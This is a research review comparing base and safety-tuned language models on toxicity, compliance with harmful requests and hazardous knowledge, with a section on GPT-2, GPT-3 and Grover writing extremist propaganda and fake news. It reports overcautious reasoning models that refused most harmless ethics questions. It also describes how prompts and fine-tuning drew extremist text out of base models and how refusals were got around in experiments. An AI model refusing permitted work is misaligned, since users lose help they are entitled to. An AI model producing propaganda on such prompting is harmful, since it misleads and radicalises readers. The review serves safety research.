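# Harmful output and hazardous knowledge in base and safety-tuned language models

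## Base models, safety-tuned models and what is compared between them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers train it in stages. In the first and longest stage, called pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of web pages, books and code. A network that has had only this training is a base model, or pretrained model. Later stages turn it into a safety-tuned model, an assistant that answers requests and refuses harmful ones. ChatGPT and Claude are safety-tuned models. Some developers publish base models as open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download, run and modify.

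Researchers compare base and safety-tuned models to learn how safety tuning affects abusive output, assistance with harmful tasks and dangerous information stored in the weights. The comparison is difficult because a base model treats a request as text to continue rather than an instruction to follow.

### What a base model does with a question

CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes pretraining as guessing, checking and updating. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training compares this guess with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters so that the right token becomes likelier. After "Mary had a little", for instance, "lamb" should get a high probability.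 For a text of tokens x₁ … xₙ, training lowers the quantity

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which falls as the network puts more probability on what people really wrote. No term in it stands for truth, helpfulness or harm. To generate text, a program picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the end and runs the network again.

A base model continues a question as if it were the opening of a document, so its output depends on the kinds of document in which similar questions occur. On a page of frequently asked questions, the answer comes next. In a forum thread, someone may quote the question first, and in an exam, the next line is often another question. CSET's *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs* says that the base version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, might continue "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", as on a test paper. An explainer from the University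 of New Mexico gives the example of a list of quiz questions, which a base model extends with more questions.

The network may still contain the answer, and can produce it when the prompt is written so that the answer comes next. When CSET gave an OpenAI model a prompt that broke off just before the name of the actress who played Rose in *Titanic*, the model filled in the correct name. Similarly, a base model will write a Python function for converting temperatures if the prompt introduces the function as the next piece of text, but it probably won't produce anything useful in response to a polite request for the same function.

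In few-shot prompting, the user puts several worked examples before the new question, say five questions each followed by its answer, so that another answer becomes the likeliest continuation. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), human raters compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. They preferred InstructGPT's output 85% of the time over that of plain GPT-3, and 71% of the time over that of GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt. The examples narrowed the gap, but much of it remained. The number of good answers a base model gives to questions asked without examples therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

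### One network, stage by stage

The training stages of Olmo 3, a family of models, are easy to follow because the Allen Institute for AI published a checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) from each one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text. The second stage, mid-training, used 100 billion tokens selected for quality and for subjects such as mathematics and code. The third extended the length of document the network could handle. Olmo 3 Base is the result of these three stages.

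The next stage was instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good answers so that it answers requests instead of just continuing the text. The larger reasoning model in the family, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on about 2.25 million such requests. The team then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that pass a check. On a cluster of up to 1,024 graphics processors, training the base model took about 47 days and all the tuning took about nine.

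Safety tuning, the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, is part of instruction tuning in this sequence rather than a separate phase. About 86,000 of the 2.25 million instruction-tuning prompts, just under 4%, come from three safety datasets, and the model learns to refuse and to answer in the same run.

Other developers have trained for helpfulness and refusal separately. CSET describes a procedure that Anthropic published in 2022, in which the company first trained a model to be as helpful as possible, so that it followed even harmful instructions, and then trained it on harmless revisions of its own answers. The model between these two stages is a helpful-only model, which has been tuned to follow instructions, unlike a base model, but not to refuse them as the finished assistant does. Companies still make such models for testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude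 Opus 5 mentions one, which it defines as a version without any safeguards. When a developer trains for helpfulness and refusal together, as with Olmo 3, the training produces no helpful-only checkpoint. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that the developer must then build one specially.

Mid-training has also blurred the boundary between pretraining and tuning. The term is recent, and *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a bridge between the two stages that strengthens skills such as mathematics and coding. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it as a working term for an intermediate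 phase that has less data than pretraining but more than tuning, and that mixes specialised material, often including instructions, with general text.

Roughly 6% of the tokens in Olmo 3's mid-training mixture are instruction data, and another 8% are worked-out reasoning. The instruction data matters when comparing base and tuned models because some of it comes from Tülu 3, the institute's earlier tuning recipe, which contains safety examples. Olmo 3 Base has therefore probably had a little training in refusal already.

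Some researchers now deliberately add safety data before instruction tuning. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) added it to the mid-training of Qwen3 models, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. After the same instruction tuning, attempts to get harmful output from the four-billion-parameter model succeeded 5.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% without the added phase. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) moves the safety material into pretraining and reports that starting earlier made models more willing to answer harmless requests. A developer's "base" label therefore no longer guarantees that a model has had no safety training.

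### Five quantities

Asking whether the base model is more harmful conflates at least five measurements, and a model can score high on one and low on another.

| Quantity | What it measures | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text unasked | How often ordinary prompts lead to abusive, hateful or otherwise harmful text; for abuse and hate the term is toxicity | An automatic classifier scores many continuations |
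| Compliance rate | The share of harmful requests that get an answer attempting the task | A person or another model sorts attempts from refusals |
| Hazardous knowledge | Information in the weights that could help someone cause mass harm | Harmless stand-in questions, usually multiple-choice |
| Ease of elicitation | How much prompting or further training it takes before a model shows what it can do | The same test before and after such effort |
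| Actionability | How far an answer would help a person carry out the task: correct, complete, specific and usable | Experts or detailed marking schemes |

Suppose three models receive a harmless request for instructions on picking a simple lock. The first is a base model. It continues the question with two more questions, as if from a hobbyists' forum, so its compliance is zero. Yet it does well on a multiple-choice quiz about the parts of a lock, and a few worked examples in the prompt are enough to get an explanation from it. Its knowledge is high and easy to elicit. The second is the same network after tuning by a cautious developer. Its compliance is also zero, but because it politely declines, and its quiz score is unchanged. The third is a much smaller model tuned only to be helpful. It always complies but gives the steps in the wrong order, so its instructions don't work. All three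 might almost never mention burglary unprompted.

Real models can also have similar knowledge but comply with dangerous requests at very different rates. Bowen and colleagues tested four commercial assistants on about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which probed knowledge close to the hazardous kind but were innocuous enough that the assistants almost never refused them. They also gave each assistant 39 openly dangerous chemistry requests. Two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, both answered between 70% and 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but o1 complied with between 10% and 15% of the dangerous requests and GPT-4o with about half. Thirty-nine requests is a small set, but the gap between at most six answers and about twenty is unlikely to be due to chance. Someone who saw only the refusals would have thought o1 knew much less than GPT-4o.

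Refusals can also suggest a capability that the model lacks. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a political influence campaign on its own. The finished model refused, and the helpful-only version, which had no safeguards, remained well below the ability the task requires. In this case the refusals were not holding back a working capability, but testing the finished model alone could not have shown this.

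Even on everyday requests, a model can comply without giving an answer the user can act on. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* separates compliant but unhelpful answers from helpful ones, and also has categories for partial and full refusals. A count of refusals would not distinguish between the two kinds of compliant answer.

Studies most easily skip elicitation, the effort to bring out what a model can do, so a weak result may reflect weak effort. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained it further to bring out as much ability as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then measured the result (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Refusals can spoil this kind of measurement. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) separately scored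 models' ability to produce harmful answers, refuse, recognise a harmful request, and explain why it is harmful. Some of the altered models refused nearly everything, including the recognition and explanation tasks, and the experimenters could not tell whether the other abilities were still there until they found a way around the refusals.

### Why the comparison needs a matched pair

If one company's base model gives more dangerous answers than another company's assistant, the difference could come from tuning, but it could as easily come from the size of the networks, their pretraining text or the year each was made. Two checkpoints from the same family share all of these. Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, which has the same architecture and differs only in its tuning, so they could attribute the changes they found, including a modest fall in toxic text, to the tuning.

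Comparing matched checkpoints also shows which measurements safety tuning changes. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes repeating the instruction tuning of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model without the safety data. The average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, went from 62.1 to 62.0. MMLU is not a test of hazardous knowledge, but the result is what one would expect if safety examples change a model's willingness to answer and not its knowledge. Bowen and colleagues report the same pattern on the chemistry questions themselves, where Llama 3 models that they tuned to be helpful-only kept their accuracy and refused far less.

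Even a comparison between an assistant and its own base model mixes two effects, because the assistant has learned both to follow instructions and to refuse. Refusal is the likely cause if the assistant gives fewer harmful answers than the base model, but if it gives more, the cause may be that it now follows instructions. The two effects can only be separated with a helpful-only model from the same family, which has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse, so the best comparison includes all three models.

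Published work seldom covers all three versions of a model (base, helpful-only and safety-tuned) and often covers only one. Some developers never release the base model. Ettinger and colleagues note that this is true of Qwen 3 32B, one of the strongest open-weight models of its size at the time. Companies keep helpful-only versions private for safety reasons, and outside evaluators mostly work through the public interface, which gives them access only to the finished model. Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports in early 2025 and found that few covered a model both with and without its safeguards. OpenAI's report on o1 was the fullest exception. The terminology was also imprecise. Meta described some Llama tests as having run "without guardrails", but the models in those tests still refused requests.

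Open model families could supply the missing safety comparisons between base and tuned models, but someone still has to run the tests. An appendix to *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a paper on another subject, lists several families whose checkpoints anyone can download. One is OLMo 2, which comes in four sizes, with checkpoints for the base model and each step of tuning. The Olmo 3 team scores its base models on general knowledge, mathematics and code, but reports safety scores only for the tuned ones. A practical reason is that most safety tests are designed for models that reply to requests.

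One question in research comparing base and safety-tuned models is whether safety tuning removes hazardous knowledge or only blocks its expression while the knowledge stays in the weights. If the knowledge were removed in the strict sense, recovering it would be about as hard as teaching it to a model that never had it. According to CSET, current tuning methods stop models from expressing harmful capabilities in most circumstances but do not remove those capabilities.

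If safety tuning only blocks access to hazardous knowledge without removing it, a base model contains whatever knowledge its safety-tuned version does, without the block. A developer who publishes the base weights therefore cannot count refusals among the protections. How much this matters depends on the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, search engines and books already allow. A base model may add almost no risk if it contains little knowledge useful to an attacker, or if nobody could act on its answers.

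## How often each kind of model writes toxic text

Toxicity is the easiest of the five quantities to measure in a base model, because the model only has to continue a text and a classifier then scores the continuation. Tuned models generally score lower on such tests than their base versions, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the test. A tuned model instructed to be offensive can score higher than its base version.

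### RealToxicityPrompts

In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues built the test that many later studies reuse. They took sentences from English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Toxic sentences are fairly rare online, so the researchers drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale instead of sampling at random. They used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic and 77,000 are not. Usually only one half of a toxic sentence is toxic, so many of the non-toxic prompts come from sentences whose second half was toxic.

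The classifier is Perspective API, a Google service that publishers use to moderate comments. It scores each text from 0 to 1, which can be read as the probability that the text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion.

For each prompt the model writes k = 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. If sᵢⱼ is the score of the j-th continuation of prompt i, and there are N prompts, the two measures are

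Expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

Toxicity probability = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[maxⱼ sᵢⱼ ≥ 0.5]

where 1[…] equals one if the condition holds and zero if it does not. The first is the average, over prompts, of the worst of the 25 continuations. The second is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more.

Both measures are based on the worst of 25 continuations, so they come out far higher than they would for a single continuation. Suppose each continuation has a 2% chance of being toxic, independently of the others. The chance that all 25 are clean is 0.98²⁵, or about 0.60, so the toxicity probability is about 40%. GPT-3 scored 50% on the non-toxic prompts. If all prompts were equally risky, that score would mean about 2.7% of its continuations were toxic, not half. The real share must be somewhat higher, because some prompts are riskier than others and a prompt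 counts only once however many of its continuations are toxic.

Toxicity probability also flattens out near the top, so a large improvement in a model can look small. A model with a 10% chance of producing toxic text in each continuation would score 93%, and one with a 5% chance would still score 72%. GPT-3 scored 87% on the toxic prompts, which is within this range.

The five base models that Gehman and colleagues tested had toxicity probabilities between 44% and 60% on non-toxic prompts. Even with no prompt, GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 33%.

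### InstructGPT under three instructions

Ouyang and colleagues ran GPT-3 and InstructGPT on 5,000 of these prompts, with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite and respectful, and with an instruction to be as offensive as possible. They took one continuation per prompt, so their figures are scores for a single attempt and not for the worst of 25. They also sampled prompts evenly across the toxicity scale, which inflates all the scores. For the largest models the results were:

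| Instruction | GPT-3 (base) | InstructGPT (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 |

The modest reduction in toxic text that InstructGPT is known for appeared only when the prompt asked for respect. Without an instruction, tuning made no difference. Human raters, who judged outputs for 1,729 prompts, found the same in both conditions. When the prompt asked for offensive text, the tuned model was clearly more toxic than the untuned one. The gap was wider for the six-billion-parameter versions, where the tuned model scored 0.512 and the untuned model 0.261.

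The instructions barely changed how toxic GPT-3's output was, while InstructGPT's output became more or less toxic as instructed. The people who rated answers during InstructGPT's training put helpfulness to the user first, even where a request might be harmful, so the model was closer to a helpful-only model than to an assistant that refuses. The result therefore shows how instruction following affects toxicity and shouldn't be used to judge safety tuning.

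A newer experiment fits the same reading. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) used hostile and neutral requests to ask nine models for statements about 34 identity groups. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a tuned model, gave hateful output 68% of the time, compared with 40% for OPT-6.7B, a base model of similar size. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b gave none. OPT and Mistral differ in more than tuning, and the totals include requests written to get past refusals. The automatic judge also disagreed with human labels on 36% of a sample of OPT's text, mostly by calling harmless text hateful, so the true figure for OPT is probably below 40%. Tuning a model to follow instructions evidently doesn't guarantee that it will produce less hateful text than a base model.

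### Llama 2 and later pairs

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open-weight models, shows the sharpest drop in toxic output between a pretrained model and its tuned version. It uses a different test, *ToxiGen* (2022), a set of 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. Half are benign and half are toxic, more by implication than by open abuse. The four pretrained Llama 2 models produced toxic text for between 21% and 26% of the prompts, and the four chat versions for between 0.00% and 0.02%. Instruction tuning lowered the rate much less in two rival seven-billion-parameter models, from 14.5% to 7.9% for Falcon and from 22.3% to 16.3% for MPT.

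These scores are more than three years old, and they depended on the test used. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, retested the smallest Llama 2 pair and found that the toxicity rate fell only from 9.2% for the base model to 6.3% for the chat model. Of their 2,400 prompts, 1,000 were a random sample of RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 came from its most severe end, and 400 concerned race, gender, age or religion. They used a hate-speech classifier instead of Perspective and took only the most likely continuation of each prompt. On the gender prompts, the chat model was toxic 15% of the time and the base model 7%, though with so few prompts the difference could be chance. In *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024), which used deliberately hostile prompts, the 70-billion-parameter chat model had the lowest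 overall toxicity score of any model compared, but still scored 17.9.

Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, returned to Perspective and tested two pairs on separate sets of toxic and non-toxic prompts. Their toxicity probability is probably a share of prompts, as in the original definition. The paper describes it as an average score, but that can't be right, because one base model has a "probability" of 98.75% and an expected maximum of only 0.84, and an average cannot exceed a maximum. The table below sets their results beside the earlier ones.

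| Pair | Test | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | ToxiGen (2023) | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Mixed prompts, hate-speech classifier (2024) | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mixed prompts, hate-speech classifier (2024) | 7.8% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Mixed prompts, hate-speech classifier (2024) | 6.6% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Toxic prompts, Perspective (2026) | 98.8% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Non-toxic prompts, Perspective (2026) | 20.3% | 2.6% |
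| Mistral 7B | Toxic prompts, Perspective (2026) | 99.5% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Non-toxic prompts, Perspective (2026) | 21.7% | 4.7% |

The tuned model scores lower in every row, but we can conclude little more from the table. The same two Llama 3.1 models score 8% and 4% in one row, 99% and 63% in another, and 20% and 3% in a third. The proportional drop is largest on non-toxic prompts, where tuning removed most of the toxic output. On toxic prompts, the tuned models still followed the prompt's tone more than half the time, although their improvement is probably understated because scores can't exceed 100%.

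More toxicity scores are available for newer models, but fewer of them compare a base model with its safety-tuned version. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found low toxicity in most of the models it tested, with no substantial difference between open-weight and proprietary ones. Developers have mostly stopped publishing toxicity scores. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, reviewed the reports on models including Qwen3, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 and found no toxicity evaluation in any of them.

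Developers now turn many instruction-tuned models into reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Kini and colleagues compared reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with instruction-tuned baselines on 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The instruction-tuned models had an average toxicity score of 17.7%. Models distilled from a stronger model's written reasoning scored 20.3%, those trained by reinforcement learning scored 31.4%, and those fine-tuned on worked examples of reasoning scored 41.9%. An instruction never to write toxic text lowered the instruction-tuned models' score to 13.5%, but the models fine-tuned on worked examples still scored 40.9%. The researchers scored only the final output, so toxic wording in the intermediate steps does not explain the reasoning models' higher scores.

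The group with the highest toxicity also refused 83% of a set of harmless questions about right and wrong, which the instruction-tuned models almost never refused. Apparently, a model can become both more toxic and more reluctant to answer. The averages rest on three or four models per training method, and the experiment has no toxicity scores for the base models, so we can't tell from it whether reasoning training returns a model to its original level of toxicity or moves it to a different one. Hawkins and colleagues do have base scores for ordinary fine-tuning. After a little further training on harmless instruction data, the tuned Gemma 2B's toxicity rose from 1.1% to 8.8%, above the base model's 5.0%.

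### Faults in the measure

Toxicity scores are only as accurate as the classifier that assigns them. When Gehman and colleagues judged 100 of GPT-2's continuations themselves, they agreed with Perspective on 80%, compared with 88% for documents written by people. They also warn that such classifiers are known to overestimate toxicity in text that mentions a minority identity, even in a plain statement such as "I'm a gay man", and in text written in African American English. This happens partly because the classifiers rely on particular words, such as swearwords and slurs.

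This could especially distort comparisons of base and tuned models. A base model writes in whatever dialect and register the prompt suggests. If its tuned version answers everything in the same careful standard English, the tuned model's toxicity score will be lower even where the base model's text was harmless. The reliance on words may also make tuned models look less toxic than they are, since a prejudiced remark in polite language contains few of the cues. Gehman and colleagues found that the racial bias was about the same whichever of their base models had written the text. That is reassuring for comparisons among base models, but it doesn't show whether the same holds for tuned ones.

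The problem remains when a language model replaces the classifier. Becker and colleagues used an automatic judge whose accuracy had been measured on an earlier collection of human-labelled, machine-written statements. Its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 0.96 for text about Christians, but only 0.75 for text about Asian people and 0.76 for text about Black people.

Another difficulty is that the prompts, such as half a sentence from a web page, suit base models better than chat assistants. A chat assistant may ask what the user wants, comment on the fragment or decline. These replies get low toxicity scores but don't show how the model would have finished the sentence. Ouyang and colleagues saw a similar problem in an intermediate version of InstructGPT trained only on example answers. It was the least toxic of their models, but raters also found that its text followed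 on from the prompt least well, perhaps because the replies were very short or broken. Some outputs are also hard to classify. One in the collection that Zhang and colleagues analysed completes an insult and then declines to engage with that kind of language.

Testers can wrap the fragment in an explicit request to continue it, as Kini and colleagues did, asking for about 150 words. This makes the task clear, but the test then partly measures obedience, and a 150-word passage has more room for toxic text than the 20 tokens of the original design. With or without the request, the scores are weak evidence of how often an assistant is abusive in ordinary use, where people seldom enter an unfinished insult for it to complete.

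Comparing new models directly with the older results will also soon be harder. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. After that, anyone comparing a new model with GPT-3 or Llama 3.1 will have to rescore the old outputs with a different classifier, which is possible only if those outputs still exist.

### Toxic text in the pretraining data

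A base model's toxicity comes from its training text, and filtering that text makes the model less toxic. When Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on non-toxic web documents, its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 48% to 23%. Continuing on toxic documents raised it to 77%. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes a related experiment that measured social bias in small models. About 3.4% of the sentences in the training text were toxic or hateful, and dropping them reduced bias significantly and hurt performance slightly. Dropping the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but reduced bias less, so the reduction in bias depended on removing toxic content and not only on the amount of text removed.

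The answer may be different for a model that will be tuned afterwards. Meta chose not to filter Llama 2's pretraining data aggressively, and *Llama 2* reports that models trained on less filtered data needed fewer safety examples later, though it gives no figures. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea directly by training versions of Olmo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. The share of 4chan posts rose from 0% to 25% across the versions in steps of five percentage points, with two training runs at each step.

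Their reasoning concerns how a network stores concepts. It represents many of them as directions in the space of its internal activations, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept i as

Eᵢ = maxⱼ≠ᵢ |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where vᵢ is the concept's direction, scaled to length one. A value near 1 means that some other concept lies along almost the same line, so that suppressing one disturbs the other. In a toy network, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. If toxicity behaves in the same way, a model that has seen more of it should be easier to detoxify without damage. The Olmo models gave some support for this: simple classifiers reading the network's activations could pick out toxic text slightly better, by about one percentage point on average, in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the clean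 one.

The next table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. The ToxiGen score comes first and the RealToxicityPrompts score second, both on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering means shifting the model's activations away from the toxic direction while it generates text.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data | 10% 4chan data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 | 49.5 / 46.1 |
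| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 / 31.0 | 29.1 / 24.8 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 / 28.0 | 37.6 / 25.8 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 38.9 / 29.7 | 27.5 / 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 | 16.3 / 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 | 2.6 / 7.1 |

The model trained with 4chan data is more toxic than the clean model before any treatment but less toxic after every treatment. Its advantage is small after training on example answers and large after training on pairs. Part of its advantage under strong steering came with more damage to its ability to predict ordinary text (a loss of 3.23, against 2.88 for the clean model). It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under medium steering with the clean model under strong steering, since the 4chan model's loss is then 2.85, close to the clean model's. In that comparison, the 4chan model scored much better on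 ToxiGen (8.2) and slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3).

Under steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training data was toxic and rose beyond that, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment. Their models were trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens, compared with up to 5.9 trillion for Olmo 3, and nobody knows whether the best share would be similar at that scale. The finding that filtering reduces bias in BabyLMs doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' results, because it concerns pretraining alone.

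Including some toxic text in pretraining may therefore be worthwhile for a developer who releases only a finished assistant. But if the developer also publishes the base weights, anyone can download and use the base model, whose RealToxicityPrompts score rose by about half with the 4chan data (first row of the table).

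## Propaganda and fake news written by GPT-2 and GPT-3

Writing propaganda depends more on style and volume than on secret knowledge. A propagandist has to sound like a news agency, a forum regular or an angry voter, often in hundreds of texts. A base model is well suited to this because it continues a text in the same tone and from the same point of view. The result may be polite, so a text with a low toxicity score can still be propaganda.

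In 2019, well before chat assistants were common, researchers started testing whether language models could write propaganda and fake news. Their experiments with GPT-2, GPT-3 and a similar model called Grover all used base models, though in one case the researchers first trained the model further on extremist writing. Readers found much of the text believable, and in two surveys it changed the opinions people gave. Most real campaigns that have since used AI reached few people, and the best-documented ones used a safety-tuned chatbot.

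### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the training data. It released the versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam or abuse. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the company hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society adapt. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the gaps between releases let the company weigh the risks and benefits as the models grew.

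During those gaps OpenAI monitored public discussion online. It found people discussing how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had misused it. This is only limited reassurance, because a state propaganda agency would be unlikely to discuss its plans on a public forum, and for most of the nine months the best version available was much smaller than the one OpenAI was worried about.

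Critics objected to the delayed release of GPT-2 from the start. Open sharing is routine and expected in AI research, as Shevlane notes in *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that uses GPT-2 as a case study. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning professor at Caltech, accused OpenAI of hyping its model, spreading fear and making research harder to reproduce. The delay was also easy to get around. In August 2019, two computer science graduates from Brown University published a replication of the full-sized model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

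The choice of testers was another problem. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* warns that researchers with early access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results, and proposes that a neutral board help choose the testers. Kreps and McCain welcomed the delay in *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times*, but they had received early access and co-authored OpenAI's report. The Middlebury Institute researchers who tested GPT-2 on extremist writing were also co-authors of that report. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) mentions the debate over GPT-2 and adds that others still recommended staged release.

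### Imitating extremists

*The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) describes work with GPT-2 and GPT-3 by the research centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, a graduate school in California.

In 2019 the centre trained GPT-2 further on extremist texts and tested it across white supremacy, Islamism, anarchism and Marxism-Leninism. For the white supremacist version, the researchers used many full-length manifestos by mass shooters. Training took 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented machine, chosen to match what a group without state backing could afford. The researchers don't give the model's size. It was still a base model, since the extra training only narrowed the kind of text it continued.

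The tuned model answered most prompts with convincingly radical text. But its output read like a manifesto whatever the prompt, and a model tuned on one ideology was hard to switch to another. Anyone who wanted forum posts, or text for a different movement, would have had to collect new material and train again.

With GPT-3, the researchers could skip this training and instead put a few examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting). They used GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which lets outside users send prompts to a model on the company's computers. InstructGPT was not yet available, so this was a base model. Without examples, GPT-3 gave neutral and mostly accurate answers to questions about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory. When the prompt included three question-and-answer pairs written from a believer's point of view, it answered the same questions the way a believer would.

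GPT-3 was also far more flexible. It produced whole threads from snippets of a defunct neo-Nazi forum, with several participants replying to one another. It wrote Russian text from English descriptions, though with more grammatical mistakes than in English, and it could produce a manifesto from the opening paragraph of a real one. It was less reliable on facts than on style. McGuffie and Newhouse call its answers about the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, generally correct, although one wrongly described the group's commander as a member of parliament.

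The published samples came from the first or second attempt at each prompt, so there was little human selection. McGuffie and Newhouse judged the texts by features that earlier research associates with radicalisation, such as building a strong group identity or giving the impression of a large movement. Nobody tested the texts on readers, though McGuffie and Newhouse recommended a survey to find out whether people would believe them. They also acknowledged that extremists' distrust of outsiders might weaken the material's effect. Their report is good evidence that imitation had become easy, but it doesn't show whether the imitations would radicalise anyone.

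They considered OpenAI's safeguards strong and worried mainly about unregulated copies of GPT-3. The safeguards were controlled access and filters around the model, which anyone with the weights of a similar base model could leave out.

### Grover and the case for releasing generators

Users can control what a base model writes by tuning it on one kind of text, as with GPT-2, or by giving it examples, as with GPT-3. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built the control into pretraining. Their model, Grover, has the same architecture as GPT-2 and comes in three sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it from scratch on 120 gigabytes of news articles, each divided into labelled fields for the website, date, authors, headline and body. During training they randomly dropped some fields and had the model predict others, so it learned to fill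 in any field from the rest. Given a website, a date and a headline, Grover writes a matching article. It can then generate an author and improve the headline.

Zellers and colleagues tested the largest version of Grover on paid online raters. They took real articles from known propaganda sites and had Grover write new ones from the same metadata. Three people rated each article's trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 3, with 100 articles in each category. Grover's propaganda averaged 2.42, compared with 2.19 for the originals, a statistically significant difference. Grover's ordinary news articles scored lower than those written by human journalists.

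The result is limited because the trustworthiness rating reflects whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which is mostly a matter of style. Propaganda sites are often badly written, and Grover, trained on thousands of news outlets, may simply have given their stories a more professional tone. Its articles also matched their headlines slightly less well, scoring 2.64 against 2.85 for the originals. Zellers and colleagues don't mention selecting articles by hand, which makes this one of the cleaner tests of what a base model can do alone.

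They then trained several models to tell Grover's articles from real ones. Grover itself was the best detector, with 92% accuracy against the largest generator, while the best of the other models reached 73%. A detector had trouble when the generator was larger than itself:

| Size of Grover detector | Against 1.5B generator | Against 355M generator | Against 124M generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 92.0% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
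| 355M | 80.8% | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| 124M | 70.1% | 80.0% | 89.2% |

Detection works partly because of how programs pick tokens. If a program samples freely from all of a model's probabilities, the text drifts further from human writing as it gets longer. To prevent this, programs often consider only the likeliest tokens, which together hold a share p of the probability, and discard the rest. A person sometimes chooses an unlikely word. If the model's probabilities were accurate, the chance that a human text of n tokens never left the top share would be

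pⁿ

which for p = 0.96 and a 500-token article is about one in 700 million. Grover's articles never leave it. A detector that models language in the same way as the generator can notice that the unlikely words are missing. Detection was hardest at values of p between roughly 0.92 and 0.98, where the text neither drifted much nor looked too tidy.

Zellers and colleagues concluded from this that researchers need access to strong generators to build defences, and that keeping models private would leave little recourse against an attacker who trained one. They estimated that copying Grover would cost about $35,000, including the data. OpenAI had reasoned the opposite way about GPT-2 that same year, although the Grover team's first step was also to release its models to researchers.

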